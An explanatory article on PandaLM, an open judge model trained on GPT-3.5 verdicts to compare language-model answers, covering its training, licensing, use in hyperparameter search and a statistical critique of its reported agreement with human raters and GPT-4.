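# PandaLM: an open judge model for comparing the answers of language models

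## What is PandaLM, and why was an open judge model wanted?

PandaLM is a language model that compares two answers to the same instruction and outputs which one is better, or "Tie" if they are about equal. It also generates a short reason for its verdict and a reference answer of its own. Its developers built it for people who train many versions of a language model and need to know which is best. In early 2023, they mostly paid human raters or sent the answers to a closed commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, available only through the company's servers. PandaLM was an early attempt to replace both with a model that a laboratory could download and run itself.

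Yidong Wang and Zhuohao Yu of Peking University share first authorship of the PandaLM paper. Wang did the work during an internship at Westlake University. The corresponding authors are Wei Ye and Shikun Zhang at Peking University and Yue Zhang at Westlake, and other contributors include researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and Carnegie Mellon University. According to the README file in the project's GitHub repository (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *PandaLM*), the first release came out on 30 April 2023 and the paper on 8 June 2023. The paper then appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *PandaLM*).

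### Tuning a model and comparing the results

After its first training, a language model only continues text. To make it follow requests, developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good answers, a step they call instruction tuning. PandaLM's developers had the example of Stanford's Alpaca in mind. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has seven billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). They tuned it on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The data cost less than $500. The training run took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

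At that price, a small group can afford to tune a model many times. Before each run, it must choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes over the data. Different hyperparameters produce a different model from the same data, and no formula gives the best values in advance. Many projects copied the Alpaca settings. A group that wants to do better has to train several versions and compare them.

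Comparing models' answers is hard because a request for an email or a summary has no single correct answer that a program could check. Wang and colleagues wanted to assess conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness, formality and adherence to instructions as well as correctness. The common solution is pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees one instruction with two answers and picks the better one. For Alpaca, five student authors compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced which, and Taori and colleagues report 90 wins for Alpaca against 89. Two equally good models would be expected to produce a result like this, but 179 decided comparisons are also too few to reliably detect a modest difference. If one model truly wins 55 per cent of the time, nearly 400 decided comparisons are needed before its expected lead is significant at the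 usual 95 per cent level. Differences between two settings of the same model can easily be that small.

A judge model is a language model that does the rater's job. Some judges are general models that a user prompts to compare answers. PandaLM is a fine-tuned judge, meaning that its developers trained it for judging. They used distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. PandaLM learned to reproduce verdicts from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT.

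### One pair, and how to score a judge

Wang and colleagues' README includes an example from their test set. The instruction is to sort a news headline praising a Banksy exhibition in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into one of several categories. Answer 1 is "Politics" and Answer 2 is "Arts & Culture". Three human raters, working independently, all chose "2", so a judge is correct only if it outputs "2". The label can also be "Tie" when neither answer is clearly better, as in a training example that asks for an instance of qualitative data, where one answer is customer feedback and the other is a customer review.

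Judge models often have a position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Users can expose it by order swapping, which means running the judge on the headline pair, exchanging the two answers and running it again. A sound judge outputs "2" and then "1". If it outputs "1" both times, it has chosen whichever answer came first, and the results give no usable information about the answers. PandaLM's developers turn such contradictory results into "Tie".

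To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. The invented figures below describe 100 pairs.

| Human label | Judge: "1" | Judge: "2" | Judge: "Tie" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 30 | 7 | 8 | 45 |
| "2" | 8 | 30 | 7 | 45 |
| "Tie" | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge matches the label, here 30 + 30 + 5 out of 100, or 65 per cent. Precision and recall look at one outcome at a time. The judge output "Tie" 20 times and was right in 5 of them, so its precision on ties is 5/20, or 0.25. There were 10 real ties and it caught 5, so its recall is 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

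F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For ties this gives 0.33. For "1" and for "2" it gives 0.71 each.

A single F1 score for the judge averages its F1 scores for each outcome, weighting the outcomes either equally or by their frequency in the human labels. This judge scores 0.58 with equal weights and 0.67 with frequency weights, because the ties it judges badly then count for little. The choice matters for PandaLM because 105 of the 999 pairs in its test set are ties. Comparing the reported recall with the accuracy shows which average was used, since recall weighted by frequency always equals accuracy. Both are the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of pairs.

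### The argument from cost

In the README, Wang and colleagues put the cost of finding good settings into a formula:

total cost = N × (C_train + C_cost)

N is the number of tuning rounds, C_train is the cost of training in one round, and C_cost is the cost of evaluation in that round. The PandaLM paper argues that evaluation can cost far more than training if it relies on human raters or a closed model.

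We can test this with invented numbers. Suppose a group runs 20 rounds of training at $100 each. In every round, three people each judge 200 pairs of answers, at two minutes a pair and $25 an hour. That takes 20 hours and costs $500 per round. The total is 20 × (100 + 500) = $12,000, of which $10,000 is for evaluation. If a closed model instead judges every pair in both orders at five cents a verdict, evaluation falls to $20 per round and the total to $2,400. With a local judge that uses $1 of computing per round, the total is $2,020.

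On these figures, nearly all of the saving comes from dropping the human raters, and a closed model achieves most of it too. The cost argument against closed models is stronger when training is very cheap. The README mentions methods that adjust only a small part of a model and finish within a few hours on a consumer graphics card. If training costs $5 per round, the total is $500 with the closed judge and $120 with the local one, and evaluation by the closed model costs more than training. But these amounts are small, and a group that could afford the 20 rounds could probably afford the extra $380.

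The formula also has no term for building the judge or for the human labels needed to check that the judge can be trusted, and it assumes one evaluation per round. For 20 versions, a group that compares each new version with the current best needs 19 comparisons, while a group that compares every version with every other needs 190, so cheap verdicts matter much more to the second group.

### Repeatable results

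Besides cost, Wang and colleagues object that evaluations by people and by closed models are hard to reproduce. Raters differ in taste, and a company can change its model without saying what it changed. Downloaded model weights stay the same, so anyone with the same file can rerun a comparison years later if they also fix the prompt, the software and the way the program picks each next word, since random sampling can produce different text on each run.

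This argument is stronger now than it was in 2023, because OpenAI has since withdrawn closed models from that period. Using a dated version of a model protects against silent changes, but only until the company withdraws that version. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Two early versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had been shut down on 13 September 2024, according to a participant in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI then set 23 October 2026 as the end date for the models still offered as gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and neither is on the list of coming shutdowns it published in November. The company gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and may sell some customers dedicated capacity afterwards, but an ordinary reader of a 2023 paper can no longer rerun these judges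 to check their verdicts.

PandaLM also has this problem, because GPT-3.5 labelled its training data and nobody can now count on the same service to judge new pairs of answers. The developers reduced the problem by publishing the verdicts of both gpt-3.5-turbo and PandaLM-7B on the test set, so outsiders can at least recompute these two judges' scores.

Repeatability is a weaker property than correctness. A judge with a fixed preference for the first answer will reproduce the same mistake every time.

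### Keeping data in house

A group that tunes a model on medical notes or company documents may be unable to send the model's answers to an outside firm. In the README, Wang and colleagues cite a press report about a leak of Samsung data through ChatGPT, and they name organisations with confidential data among their intended users. Their abstract lists "privacy protection" as one of the difficulties of evaluation, which they address by having PandaLM run without an outside service.

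"Privacy" here means only that the data need not leave the building. The developers offer no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one person's record. Running the judge locally removes one recipient of the data, but the user still has to secure the machine. For example, PandaLM's own demonstration program accepts connections on all of the computer's network interfaces by default, so other machines on the network may be able to reach it unless a firewall blocks them. Every judge with downloadable weights offers the same privacy benefit, including a general open model prompted to compare answers. In early 2023, however, prompting a general open model worked poorly, since the original LLaMA often failed even to follow the requested output format. This was a good part of the reason for training a specialized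 judge.

### What "open" covers

The repository's code is under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. PandaLM-7B is a tuned version of LLaMA 7B, and the developers state in the README that its weights follow the LLaMA licence. Meta released LLaMA for noncommercial research and granted access case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). But the *PandaLM* model card on Hugging Face, where the team hosts the weights under the account name WeOpenML, has the conflicting label "apache-2.0". It is safer to follow the stricter terms, because a developer who tunes someone else's model cannot loosen the terms on which they received it. Taori and colleagues reasoned the same way about Alpaca and prohibited all commercial use.

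They gave a further reason, which is also relevant to PandaLM. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Alpaca's data came from an OpenAI model. PandaLM's training instructions come from the Alpaca data and its labels from GPT-3.5, so the restriction may apply to both. Whether a judge model competes with OpenAI is debatable, and PandaLM's README does not address this. PandaLM's developers published the training data, but according to the README, a licence for it is still to come. The last change to the repository recorded by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, was on 22 May 2024, just after the developers had repaired a dead link to the data.

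The noncommercial licence lets university laboratories with little money use PandaLM freely for research. It restricts the other intended users, companies with confidential data and a product to sell, even though they had the most to gain from a judge that runs in house.

The 7B weights are still available in WeOpenML's *PandaLM-7B-v1* file list, which includes a compact copy of about 13.5 gigabytes. The developers recommend a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory for their demonstration program. Few people seem to download the model now. A recent copy of WeOpenML's model page shows 46 downloads in a month.

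Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that PandaLM-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, surpasses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its weights do not appear to have been released. The three models that WeOpenML lists on Hugging Face are PandaLM-7B and two other 7B models, which the team tuned to compare the Alpaca settings with its own. The README mentions an upload of the 7B judge only. Outsiders can therefore rerun the 7B judge on the published test set, but to check the claim about the 70B judge they would have to train one themselves, on hardware far beyond a single consumer graphics card.

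## How was PandaLM trained, and how was it used to tune other models?

PandaLM's developers trained it on GPT-3.5's verdicts because they needed hundreds of thousands of labelled answer pairs, far more than they could pay people to judge. They generated the answers with open models.

### The training data

The instructions come from the 52,000 in the Alpaca data. Some have an additional input, such as a text to summarize. To get answers, Wang and colleagues tuned five open models with Alpaca's data and settings: the 7B versions of LLaMA, OPT and Bloom, and the slightly smaller Pythia-6.9B and Cerebras-GPT-6.7B. Each pair consists of two models' answers to the same instruction. For each pair, they prompted GPT-3.5 for a verdict, a short reason and a reference answer. They designed the prompts to cover faults such as bad logic, repetition and irrelevance, as well as the qualities they wanted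 to assess.

GPT-3.5 had a position bias even with these prompts, so the developers removed samples whose verdicts conflicted when the answers were swapped. According to WeOpenML's README, filtering cut about 1 million samples to 300,000. The million probably includes each pair of answers in both orders, since five models form ten pairs, and 52,000 instructions therefore give 520,000 pairs, or 1.04 million samples. If so, and if most of the removed samples had conflicting verdicts, GPT-3.5's verdicts conflicted on roughly 40 per cent of the pairs if the developers kept each consistent pair in one order, or roughly 70 per cent if they kept both orders.

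The filter catches only mistakes that depend on the order of the answers. If GPT-3.5 chooses the longer answer in both orders, its two verdicts agree and the sample stays in the training data. The filter also tends to remove close pairs, because a slight position bias is enough to reverse a close verdict. PandaLM was therefore probably trained on fewer difficult comparisons than its users might expect.

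PandaLM's human labels are in its test set, not in its training data. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judge models, wrongly describes PandaLM as tuned on human preference data that its authors had collected.

### One training example

The training text has a fixed template, which opens with a request to evaluate two responses and write a reference answer. Six headed parts follow. This is how they look for the example about qualitative data:

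| Part | Text in the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find an example of the given kind of data | Alpaca data |
| Input | Qualitative data | Alpaca data |
| Response 1 | Customer feedback, in a full sentence | One tuned model |
| Response 2 | A customer review, in a full sentence | Another tuned model |
| Evaluation | "Tie", then the reason: both are correct and similar | GPT-3.5 |
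| Reference | An interview transcript, in a full sentence | GPT-3.5 |

When someone uses PandaLM, the program fills in the first four parts and the model generates the other two.

PandaLM generates its verdict, such as "Tie", before the reason and the reference answer. A language model generates text from left to right, and each word can depend only on what comes before it, so neither the reason nor the reference answer can inform the verdict. Users can read the reason as a plausible defence of the verdict, but not as a record of how the model reached it.

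Other judges can benefit from writing the reason first. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) prompted several judges to explain before deciding. With this prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the PandaLM test set rose from 64.4 to 70.0 per cent. PandaLM still put the verdict first, as it had learned to do in training.

### Training and use

PandaLM-7B has no separate component for choosing among the three outcomes. It learned verdicts, reasons and reference answers in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). For an input x and a target text of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training loss is

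L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that GPT-3.5 wrote. In the example above, the verdict is 1 of the 21 words in the target text. If every word counts about equally, most of the training signal comes from the reason and the reference answer.

Wang and colleagues trained PandaLM from LLaMA-7B for two epochs, or passes over the data, on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They cut inputs off at 1,024 tokens. Each processor handled two samples at a time and added up the results of eight steps before each weight update, so each update used 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 samples. For 300,000 samples, two epochs comes to about 4,700 updates.

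The developers trained PandaLM with AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights). The learning rate was 0.00002 and fell along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. Alpaca's developers had used the same optimizer, learning rate and schedule, which were among the settings PandaLM was meant to help other groups improve on.

To use PandaLM, a researcher gives the accompanying program either several models or files of their answers. The program compares the answers in both orders. According to *JudgeBench*, the official code uses beam search with four beams, which keeps the four most probable partial texts at each step. Standard beam search involves no random sampling, which helps make the results repeatable, as the developers wanted.

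Counting conflicting verdicts as ties prevents position bias from giving either model an unfair lead. But a "Tie" can then mean either that PandaLM judged the answers equal in both orders or that its two verdicts conflicted. Measuring how often they conflict requires saving the verdict for each order.

### Did the special training help?

Wang and colleagues compared PandaLM with untuned LLaMA and with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned for conversation. Untuned LLaMA had trouble with the output format, so they calculated the probability each model gave to three continuations and took the most probable as its verdict: that Response 1 is better, that Response 2 is better, or that the two are similar. They also alternated the order of the answers and, in some runs, put five solved examples in the prompt.

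| Judge | Accuracy on the PandaLM test set (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 12.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, five examples | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-30B, no examples | 31.4 |
| LLaMA-30B, five examples | 42.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 15.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.2 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3 |

PandaLM-7B did far better than a model four times its size. But the other models' scores are too low to measure well whether they can tell a better answer from a worse one. Random guessing among three outcomes would get 33 per cent, and always outputting "2" would get 47 per cent, more than any of the six. LLaMA-7B's 12.1 per cent is close to the 10.5 per cent for always outputting "Tie". Perhaps the continuation about similar answers was the most probable text, or a position bias produced conflicting verdicts that became ties. The comparison is good evidence that a laboratory could not use these models as judges in this way, but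 it doesn't show how much training they would have needed.

To test whether the reasons and reference answers helped, the developers also trained a version of PandaLM on the verdicts alone. Its accuracy on the test set was 0.4725, compared with 0.5926 for the normal version. The developers concluded that without explanations, the model has difficulty identifying the better answer.

A simpler explanation for the accuracy of 0.4725 is that the verdict-only model may have failed to learn in this training run, perhaps because of an unsuitable learning rate or a fault in the code. In the test set, 472 of the 999 pairs have the label "2", so a model that outputs "2" for every pair would have an accuracy of exactly 472/999, or 0.4725. Its F1 score, weighted by how common each label is, would be 0.303. The verdict-only model scored 0.315, so it must have given a different verdict on some pairs, but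 probably on very few.

If that is what happened, the tie rule would have reduced this version's accuracy to 105/999, or 0.105, because a judge that outputs "2" in both orders contradicts itself every time. The developers would have had to score it in one order only, although they describe using both orders for PandaLM-7B, so the two accuracies may not be comparable.

Verdicts alone can be enough to train a judge. When Huang and colleagues trained their own judges on PandaLM's data, two that learned only to classify pairs reached accuracies of 70.9 and 72.3 per cent, against 72.4 for one that generated text. These figures are comparable only with each other, because Huang and colleagues also measured a higher accuracy for the original PandaLM-7B than its developers had. The similar accuracies suggest that the weak result came from that particular run and not from the lack of explanations.

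### Searching 80 configurations

Wang and colleagues then used PandaLM to look for better settings for the same five models. The Alpaca settings are AdamW, a learning rate of 2e-5, a cosine schedule and three epochs. They tried four learning rates (2e-6, 1e-5, 2e-5 and 2e-4), two optimizers (AdamW and the simpler SGD) and two schedules (cosine and linear), and considered the weights saved after each of five epochs. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 80 configurations per model but requires only 16 training runs, because each run produces five configurations.

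Comparing every pair of the 80 configurations would have taken 3,160 comparisons per model, so the developers divided them into four blocks of 20. Within each block, they compared configurations one after another, keeping the winner each time, and then compared the four block winners in the same way. That takes 19 comparisons per block and 3 in the final, or 79 per model. Running each comparison twice for five models gives 790, which is consistent with the roughly 800 they report. The drawback is that a good configuration is eliminated if it loses once by chance.

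For the final test, human raters, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compared each winner's answers to 170 instructions with those of the same model tuned with the Alpaca settings. The table gives wins and losses for the new settings and leaves out ties. The last column is the average score on four standard benchmarks, first with the Alpaca settings and then with the new ones.

| Model | Settings from the search | Human raters | GPT-4 | Benchmark average (%) |
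|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | AdamW, 1e-5, linear, 4 epochs | 82–21 | 40–17 | 48.79 → 50.31 |
| Bloom | SGD, 2e-5, cosine, 5 epochs | 79–23 | 44–34 | 41.70 → 41.38 |
| Cerebras-GPT | SGD, 2e-5, linear | 88–25 | 60–20 | 38.36 → 37.52 |
| OPT | AdamW, 2e-5, linear, 5 epochs | 68–26 | 39–30 | 41.01 → 41.06 |
| Pythia | SGD, 1e-5, cosine, 5 epochs | 82–31 | 52–30 | 41.55 → 42.55 |

On average, the new settings won 79.8 comparisons and lost 25.2 according to human raters, won 47.0 and lost 26.2 according to GPT-4, and won 51.6 and lost 25.0 according to GPT-3.5. The human result is clear for every model, since even OPT's 68 wins to 26 losses would occur very rarely if the two versions were equally good. In GPT-4's ratings, the new settings' leads for Bloom and OPT are small enough to be chance.

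The benchmark results are less favourable. The benchmarks test school science (ARC), choosing a sensible ending to a text (HellaSwag), exam subjects (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The average score rose for three models and fell for two, and OPT's rise of 0.05 points is negligible. Cerebras-GPT had the most wins among human raters but the largest fall on the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that evaluation also needs subjective comparisons. That is reasonable, because people can prefer an answer for its style or completeness even when the model has no more knowledge than before. The mixed results also mean that the search did not reliably make the models more capable.

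Hugging Face's public leaderboard provides an outside check on the LLaMA results. An automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, posted the scores of both versions under the title *Adding Evaluation Results*. The version with the new settings scored higher on all four of these benchmarks, by an average of 1.5 points, which is almost the same margin as in the paper. It also scored slightly higher on two others. But it scored only 15.6 against 26.0 on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, which made its overall average lower, at 41.3 against 41.8.

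In some smaller experiments, PandaLM-7B also judged ordinary tuning against LoRA, a low-compute method that trains only a small set of added weights. It favoured ordinary tuning for all five models, by 48 to 28 for LLaMA and 71 to 21 for Pythia. If these verdicts are right, the low-compute training that makes a local judge most attractive also tends to produce worse models. In a ranking of all ten tuned models, LLaMA with the Alpaca settings came second, above the improved versions of the other four. The choice of starting model therefore seems to matter more than the settings, although this ranking, like the LoRA results, depends only on PandaLM's verdicts.

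### How much of the gain came from PandaLM?

The main experiment compares the settings chosen by a search with a single default. People preferred the answers from the chosen settings, but many other ways of choosing might have found settings just as good. A control would need to apply another selection method, such as random choice or GPT-4's verdicts, to the same 80 configurations and have the same raters judge the results.

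Simply training all five models for five epochs might have produced much of the improvement without any judge. The Alpaca settings use three epochs, while the four winning settings with a stated number of epochs use four or five. OPT's winning settings have the same optimizer and learning rate as the Alpaca settings, so its gain can come only from the two extra epochs or the different schedule. Wang and colleagues found that performance often peaked around the fourth or fifth epoch, though they warn that no setting is best for every model.

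Three of the winners also use SGD with a very low learning rate, which is surprising because SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW to change a large language model noticeably. AdamW adjusts each weight's step size to the recent gradients, whereas plain SGD does not. Comparing the training losses would help show what these three models learned.

PandaLM-7B's own verdicts on LLaMA raise further doubt. On the 170 instructions, the paper reports win rates of 19.41 per cent for the new settings and 15.88 per cent for the Alpaca settings, or 33 wins against 27. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Human raters gave the new settings 82 wins against 21. PandaLM-7B guided the search for the new settings but could barely distinguish them from the Alpaca settings, so its verdicts can hardly account for the gap that human raters found.

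The closest alternative to PandaLM in the paper is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, on which lower is better. LLaMA had a perplexity of 2.75 with the Alpaca settings and 2.81 with the new ones. Choosing between the two by perplexity would have meant keeping the Alpaca version, which the human raters liked less. This favours PandaLM, but it concerns only one pair of models and does not show which of the 80 configurations had the lowest perplexity.

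Wang and colleagues probably used the same 170 instructions, which come from the PandaLM test set, both to choose settings and to measure the final result. They write in their introduction that PandaLM identifies the best candidate "on the validation set", and they later use the same term for the 170 instructions in the final test. Researchers normally use separate data for the two steps. If Wang and colleagues did not, some of the measured gain may be luck that would disappear on new instructions.

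A rough calculation limits how much luck could contribute. If all 80 configurations were equally good and PandaLM always agreed with the raters, one configuration's lead over the default would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the number of decided pairs. The highest of 80 such leads would be, on average, at most about 2.4 standard deviations above zero, or about 25 pairs for the human raters and 21 for GPT-4. The actual lead averaged 54.6 pairs with the human raters, so luck cannot explain most of it. With GPT-4 as the rater, the lead averaged 20.8 pairs, which luck could explain under these extreme assumptions.

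## How closely does PandaLM agree with human raters and with GPT-4?

PandaLM-7B agrees with human raters on 59.3 per cent of the PandaLM test set, GPT-4 on 66.5 per cent and PandaLM-70B on 66.9 per cent. Interpreting these figures requires knowing which pairs the developers kept in the test set and how each judge used the verdict "Tie".

### The test set

Wang and colleagues took the instructions from the human evaluation set of self-instruct, an earlier project that used a language model to generate instruction data. People wrote these instructions with nearly a hundred apps and websites in mind, including Grammarly and Wikipedia. The answers come from the same five tuned models as those in PandaLM's training data. PandaLM was therefore trained on answers in the same style, which probably helped it.

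Three raters from an annotation company labelled every pair independently, for $50 an hour. They had no earlier connection with the developers, who trained them to consider clarity, conciseness and the other qualities PandaLM should assess. The developers started with about 2,500 pairs and dropped those on which the raters strongly disagreed, which they thought required extra knowledge or information that was hard to obtain. Of the 999 remaining pairs, 422 have the label "1", 472 have "2" and 105 have "Tie".

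This cut removed about 60 per cent of the pairs, probably the hardest ones, so judges are likely to do worse on ordinary pairs than on the test set. The test set also has few ties compared with the work PandaLM was meant for. Ties make up 10.5 per cent of the test set, but when human raters compared the new settings with the Alpaca settings, they called ties in 325 of 850 comparisons, or 38 per cent.

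The pairs are also not fully independent. The original 2,500 pairs come from only about 250 instructions, with ten pairs each, and many of the 999 pairs share an instruction.

### How well the raters agreed with each other

Two raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If both raters use the labels as often as they occur in the test set, p_e is 0.105² + 0.422² + 0.472², or about 0.41. Two raters who agree on 91 per cent of pairs would then have a kappa of (0.91 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 0.85.

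WeOpenML's README lists kappas of 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88 for the three pairs of raters, which correspond to agreement on roughly 91 to 93 per cent of the test set. But the developers calculated them after dropping the answer pairs that caused the most disagreement, which raises kappa by design. Suppose two raters agreed on 92 per cent of the kept pairs and half of the dropped ones. Over all 2,500 pairs they would agree 67 per cent of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43. The reported kappas are evidence that the kept labels are consistent, but they don't measure how well people agree on such comparisons in general.

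### Agreement with the human labels

Wang and colleagues report the accuracy and F1 scores below. The last column is calculated from their published win counts, which do not cover the 70B models.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | F1 score | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 0.582 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5 | 0.618 | 0.50 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3 | 0.546 | 0.38 |
| PandaLM-70B, trained with LoRA | 61.9 | 0.665 | – |
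| PandaLM-70B | 66.9 | 0.692 | – |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call PandaLM-7B "comparable" to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That is generous for GPT-4, which matched 664 labels while PandaLM-7B matched 592. The gap of 72 pairs would be more than three times its standard error even if the two judges' errors were unrelated. PandaLM-7B is closer to GPT-3.5, which it learned from and which matched 629 labels.

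The developers suggest the raters' kappa of 0.85 as a benchmark for the judge, with 0.90 as a more ambitious target. The three judges' kappas, in the last column, are all far below both.

PandaLM-7B does much better at ranking whole models. In nine of the ten match-ups between the five tuned models, it favours the same model as the human raters. The exception is Bloom against Pythia, where the raters' verdicts were almost even, at 47 wins to 49. Mistakes on single pairs partly cancel out across a hundred comparisons, and a group choosing between models mainly needs the overall winner. But PandaLM-7B's margins are often much smaller than the raters'. The raters preferred Pythia to OPT by 53 to 32, while PandaLM-7B preferred it by only 32 to 30. These smaller margins make PandaLM-7B more likely to miss a modest difference between two versions of one model.

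### What "88.28% of GPT-4's" ability means

According to WeOpenML's README, PandaLM-7B achieves 93.75 per cent of GPT-3.5's evaluation ability and 88.28 per cent of GPT-4's, "in terms of F1-score". The second figure is PandaLM-7B's F1 score divided by GPT-4's (0.5456/0.6180), and each score measures agreement with the human labels. The figure does not measure how often the two models give the same verdict.

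A reader can infer almost nothing from such a ratio about how often two judges agree with each other. GPT-4 was right on 664 pairs and PandaLM-7B on 592, so both were right on at least 257 pairs, and they may have agreed on no others. They must have disagreed on at least 72 pairs. The two accuracies are therefore compatible with any rate of agreement from about 26 to 93 per cent.

### Too many ties

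The win counts also show that all three judge models called far more ties than people did. Human raters called 105, PandaLM-7B 297, GPT-3.5 318 and GPT-4 330. Even if PandaLM-7B had matched every tie called by the human raters, its other 192 ties would be wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 807/999, or about 81 per cent. For GPT-4 the limit is about 77 per cent. These limits, like the estimates below, are inferred from the published tables.

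Wang and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as "Tie" for all the judges, which probably produced many of these ties. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge prefers the wrong answer. The reported precision, recall and F1 scores allow an estimate of that rate, assuming each judge recognizes "1" and "2" equally well.

| Judge | Ties called | Correct winner chosen | Opposite winner chosen |
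|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 318 | about 560 | about 85 |
| GPT-4 | 330 | about 585 | about 55 |
| PandaLM-7B | 297 | about 530 | about 130 |
| PandaLM-70B | about 240 | about 600 | about 115 |

The remaining verdicts chose a winner where people saw a tie. In most of its errors, GPT-4 declared a tie where people chose a winner. When it chose a winner, it was right about 88 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for PandaLM-7B. PandaLM-7B reversed the human preference more than twice as often as GPT-4, a larger difference than the seven-point gap in accuracy suggests.

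### Does PandaLM-70B surpass GPT-4?

The developers base their claim that PandaLM outperforms GPT-4 on a small lead in accuracy and a large one in F1. PandaLM gave 668 correct verdicts on the 999 pairs, and GPT-4 gave 664. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a lead of four pairs is no evidence that PandaLM is more accurate.

The F1 lead, 0.692 against 0.618, seems to come from comparing two different averages. For both 70B models, recall equals accuracy, which is always the case when the average is weighted by the frequency of each label. GPT-4 has a recall of 0.6815 and an accuracy of 0.6647, so its scores must use a different average. Macro averaging, which weights the three outcomes equally, reproduces the precision, recall and F1 scores of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PandaLM-7B to within 0.002.

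Weighted averaging produces higher F1 scores on this test set. The effect is clear in the LoRA version of PandaLM-70B, which matched 46 fewer labels than GPT-4 but has a higher F1 score. When both models' scores are averaged the same way, PandaLM-70B no longer leads. The estimated F1 scores are 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.69 for PandaLM-70B with weighted averaging, or 0.62 and 0.61 with macro averaging. PandaLM-70B roughly equals the GPT-4 of its time on this test, but it probably reverses about twice as many preferences.

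### Tests with GPT-4 as the standard

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 directly in law and biomedicine. They used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and from PubMedQA and BioASQ, two collections of biomedical questions. The answers came from open models such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Wang and colleagues didn't have time to hire raters, so they used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference labels.

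| Questions | PandaLM-7B agrees with GPT-4 (%) | PandaLM-70B agrees with GPT-4 (%) | Smallest sample that fits both figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 47.2 | 66.0 | 53 |
| PubMedQA | 61.5 | 76.9 | 13 |
| BioASQ | 51.5 | 77.3 | 66 |

The larger model agrees with GPT-4 more often in every case, but the sample sizes are doubtful. The developers describe sets of about 1,000 questions. Shares of 1,000 pairs would have at most three decimal places, but the figures for PubMedQA are 0.6154 and 0.7692, which match 8/13 and 10/13 to four places. If there were only 13 pairs, the larger model's advantage is two verdicts. Larger samples could also produce these figures, so the last column gives minimum sizes.

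GPT-4 disagreed with a third of the human labels on the main test set, so high agreement with GPT-4 would not show that PandaLM is right. The developers added a human evaluation of 30 BioASQ samples and report that PandaLM-7B and GPT-4 both tended to favour Vicuna over Alpaca. This result concerns which model is better overall, and they don't report how often either judge agreed with people on individual pairs.

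### Answers from unfamiliar models

To test PandaLM on models not used in its training, Wang and colleagues compared tuned versions of the original LLaMA models with tuned versions of Llama 2. Each comparison used 100 pairs. They do not say which size of PandaLM they used as the judge. The table shows wins for the older model, wins for the newer one, and ties.

| Comparison | PandaLM | Human raters | Recall (%) |
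|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B | 23–61–16 | 23–70–7 | 71 |
| LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 13B | 18–73–9 | 20–68–12 | 68 |
| LLaMA 65B and Llama 2 70B | 20–66–14 | 34–56–10 | 66 |

PandaLM picked the same overall winner as people each time. The recall figures are probably weighted, which would make them equal to accuracy. If so, PandaLM was slightly more accurate here than on the main test set.

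But high accuracy was easier to reach because Llama 2 won most of the comparisons. Always choosing it would have matched the human label on 70, 68 and 56 per cent of the pairs. PandaLM did not know which model had written which answer, so it could not follow that strategy, but two judges who both usually prefer Llama 2's answers will often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.43, 0.30 and 0.38. These values are similar to PandaLM-7B's 0.38 on the main test set, so there is no sign that its judgment got much worse on unfamiliar models. However, the test covers only one family of models, and PandaLM itself came from that family.

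### Why other groups report higher scores

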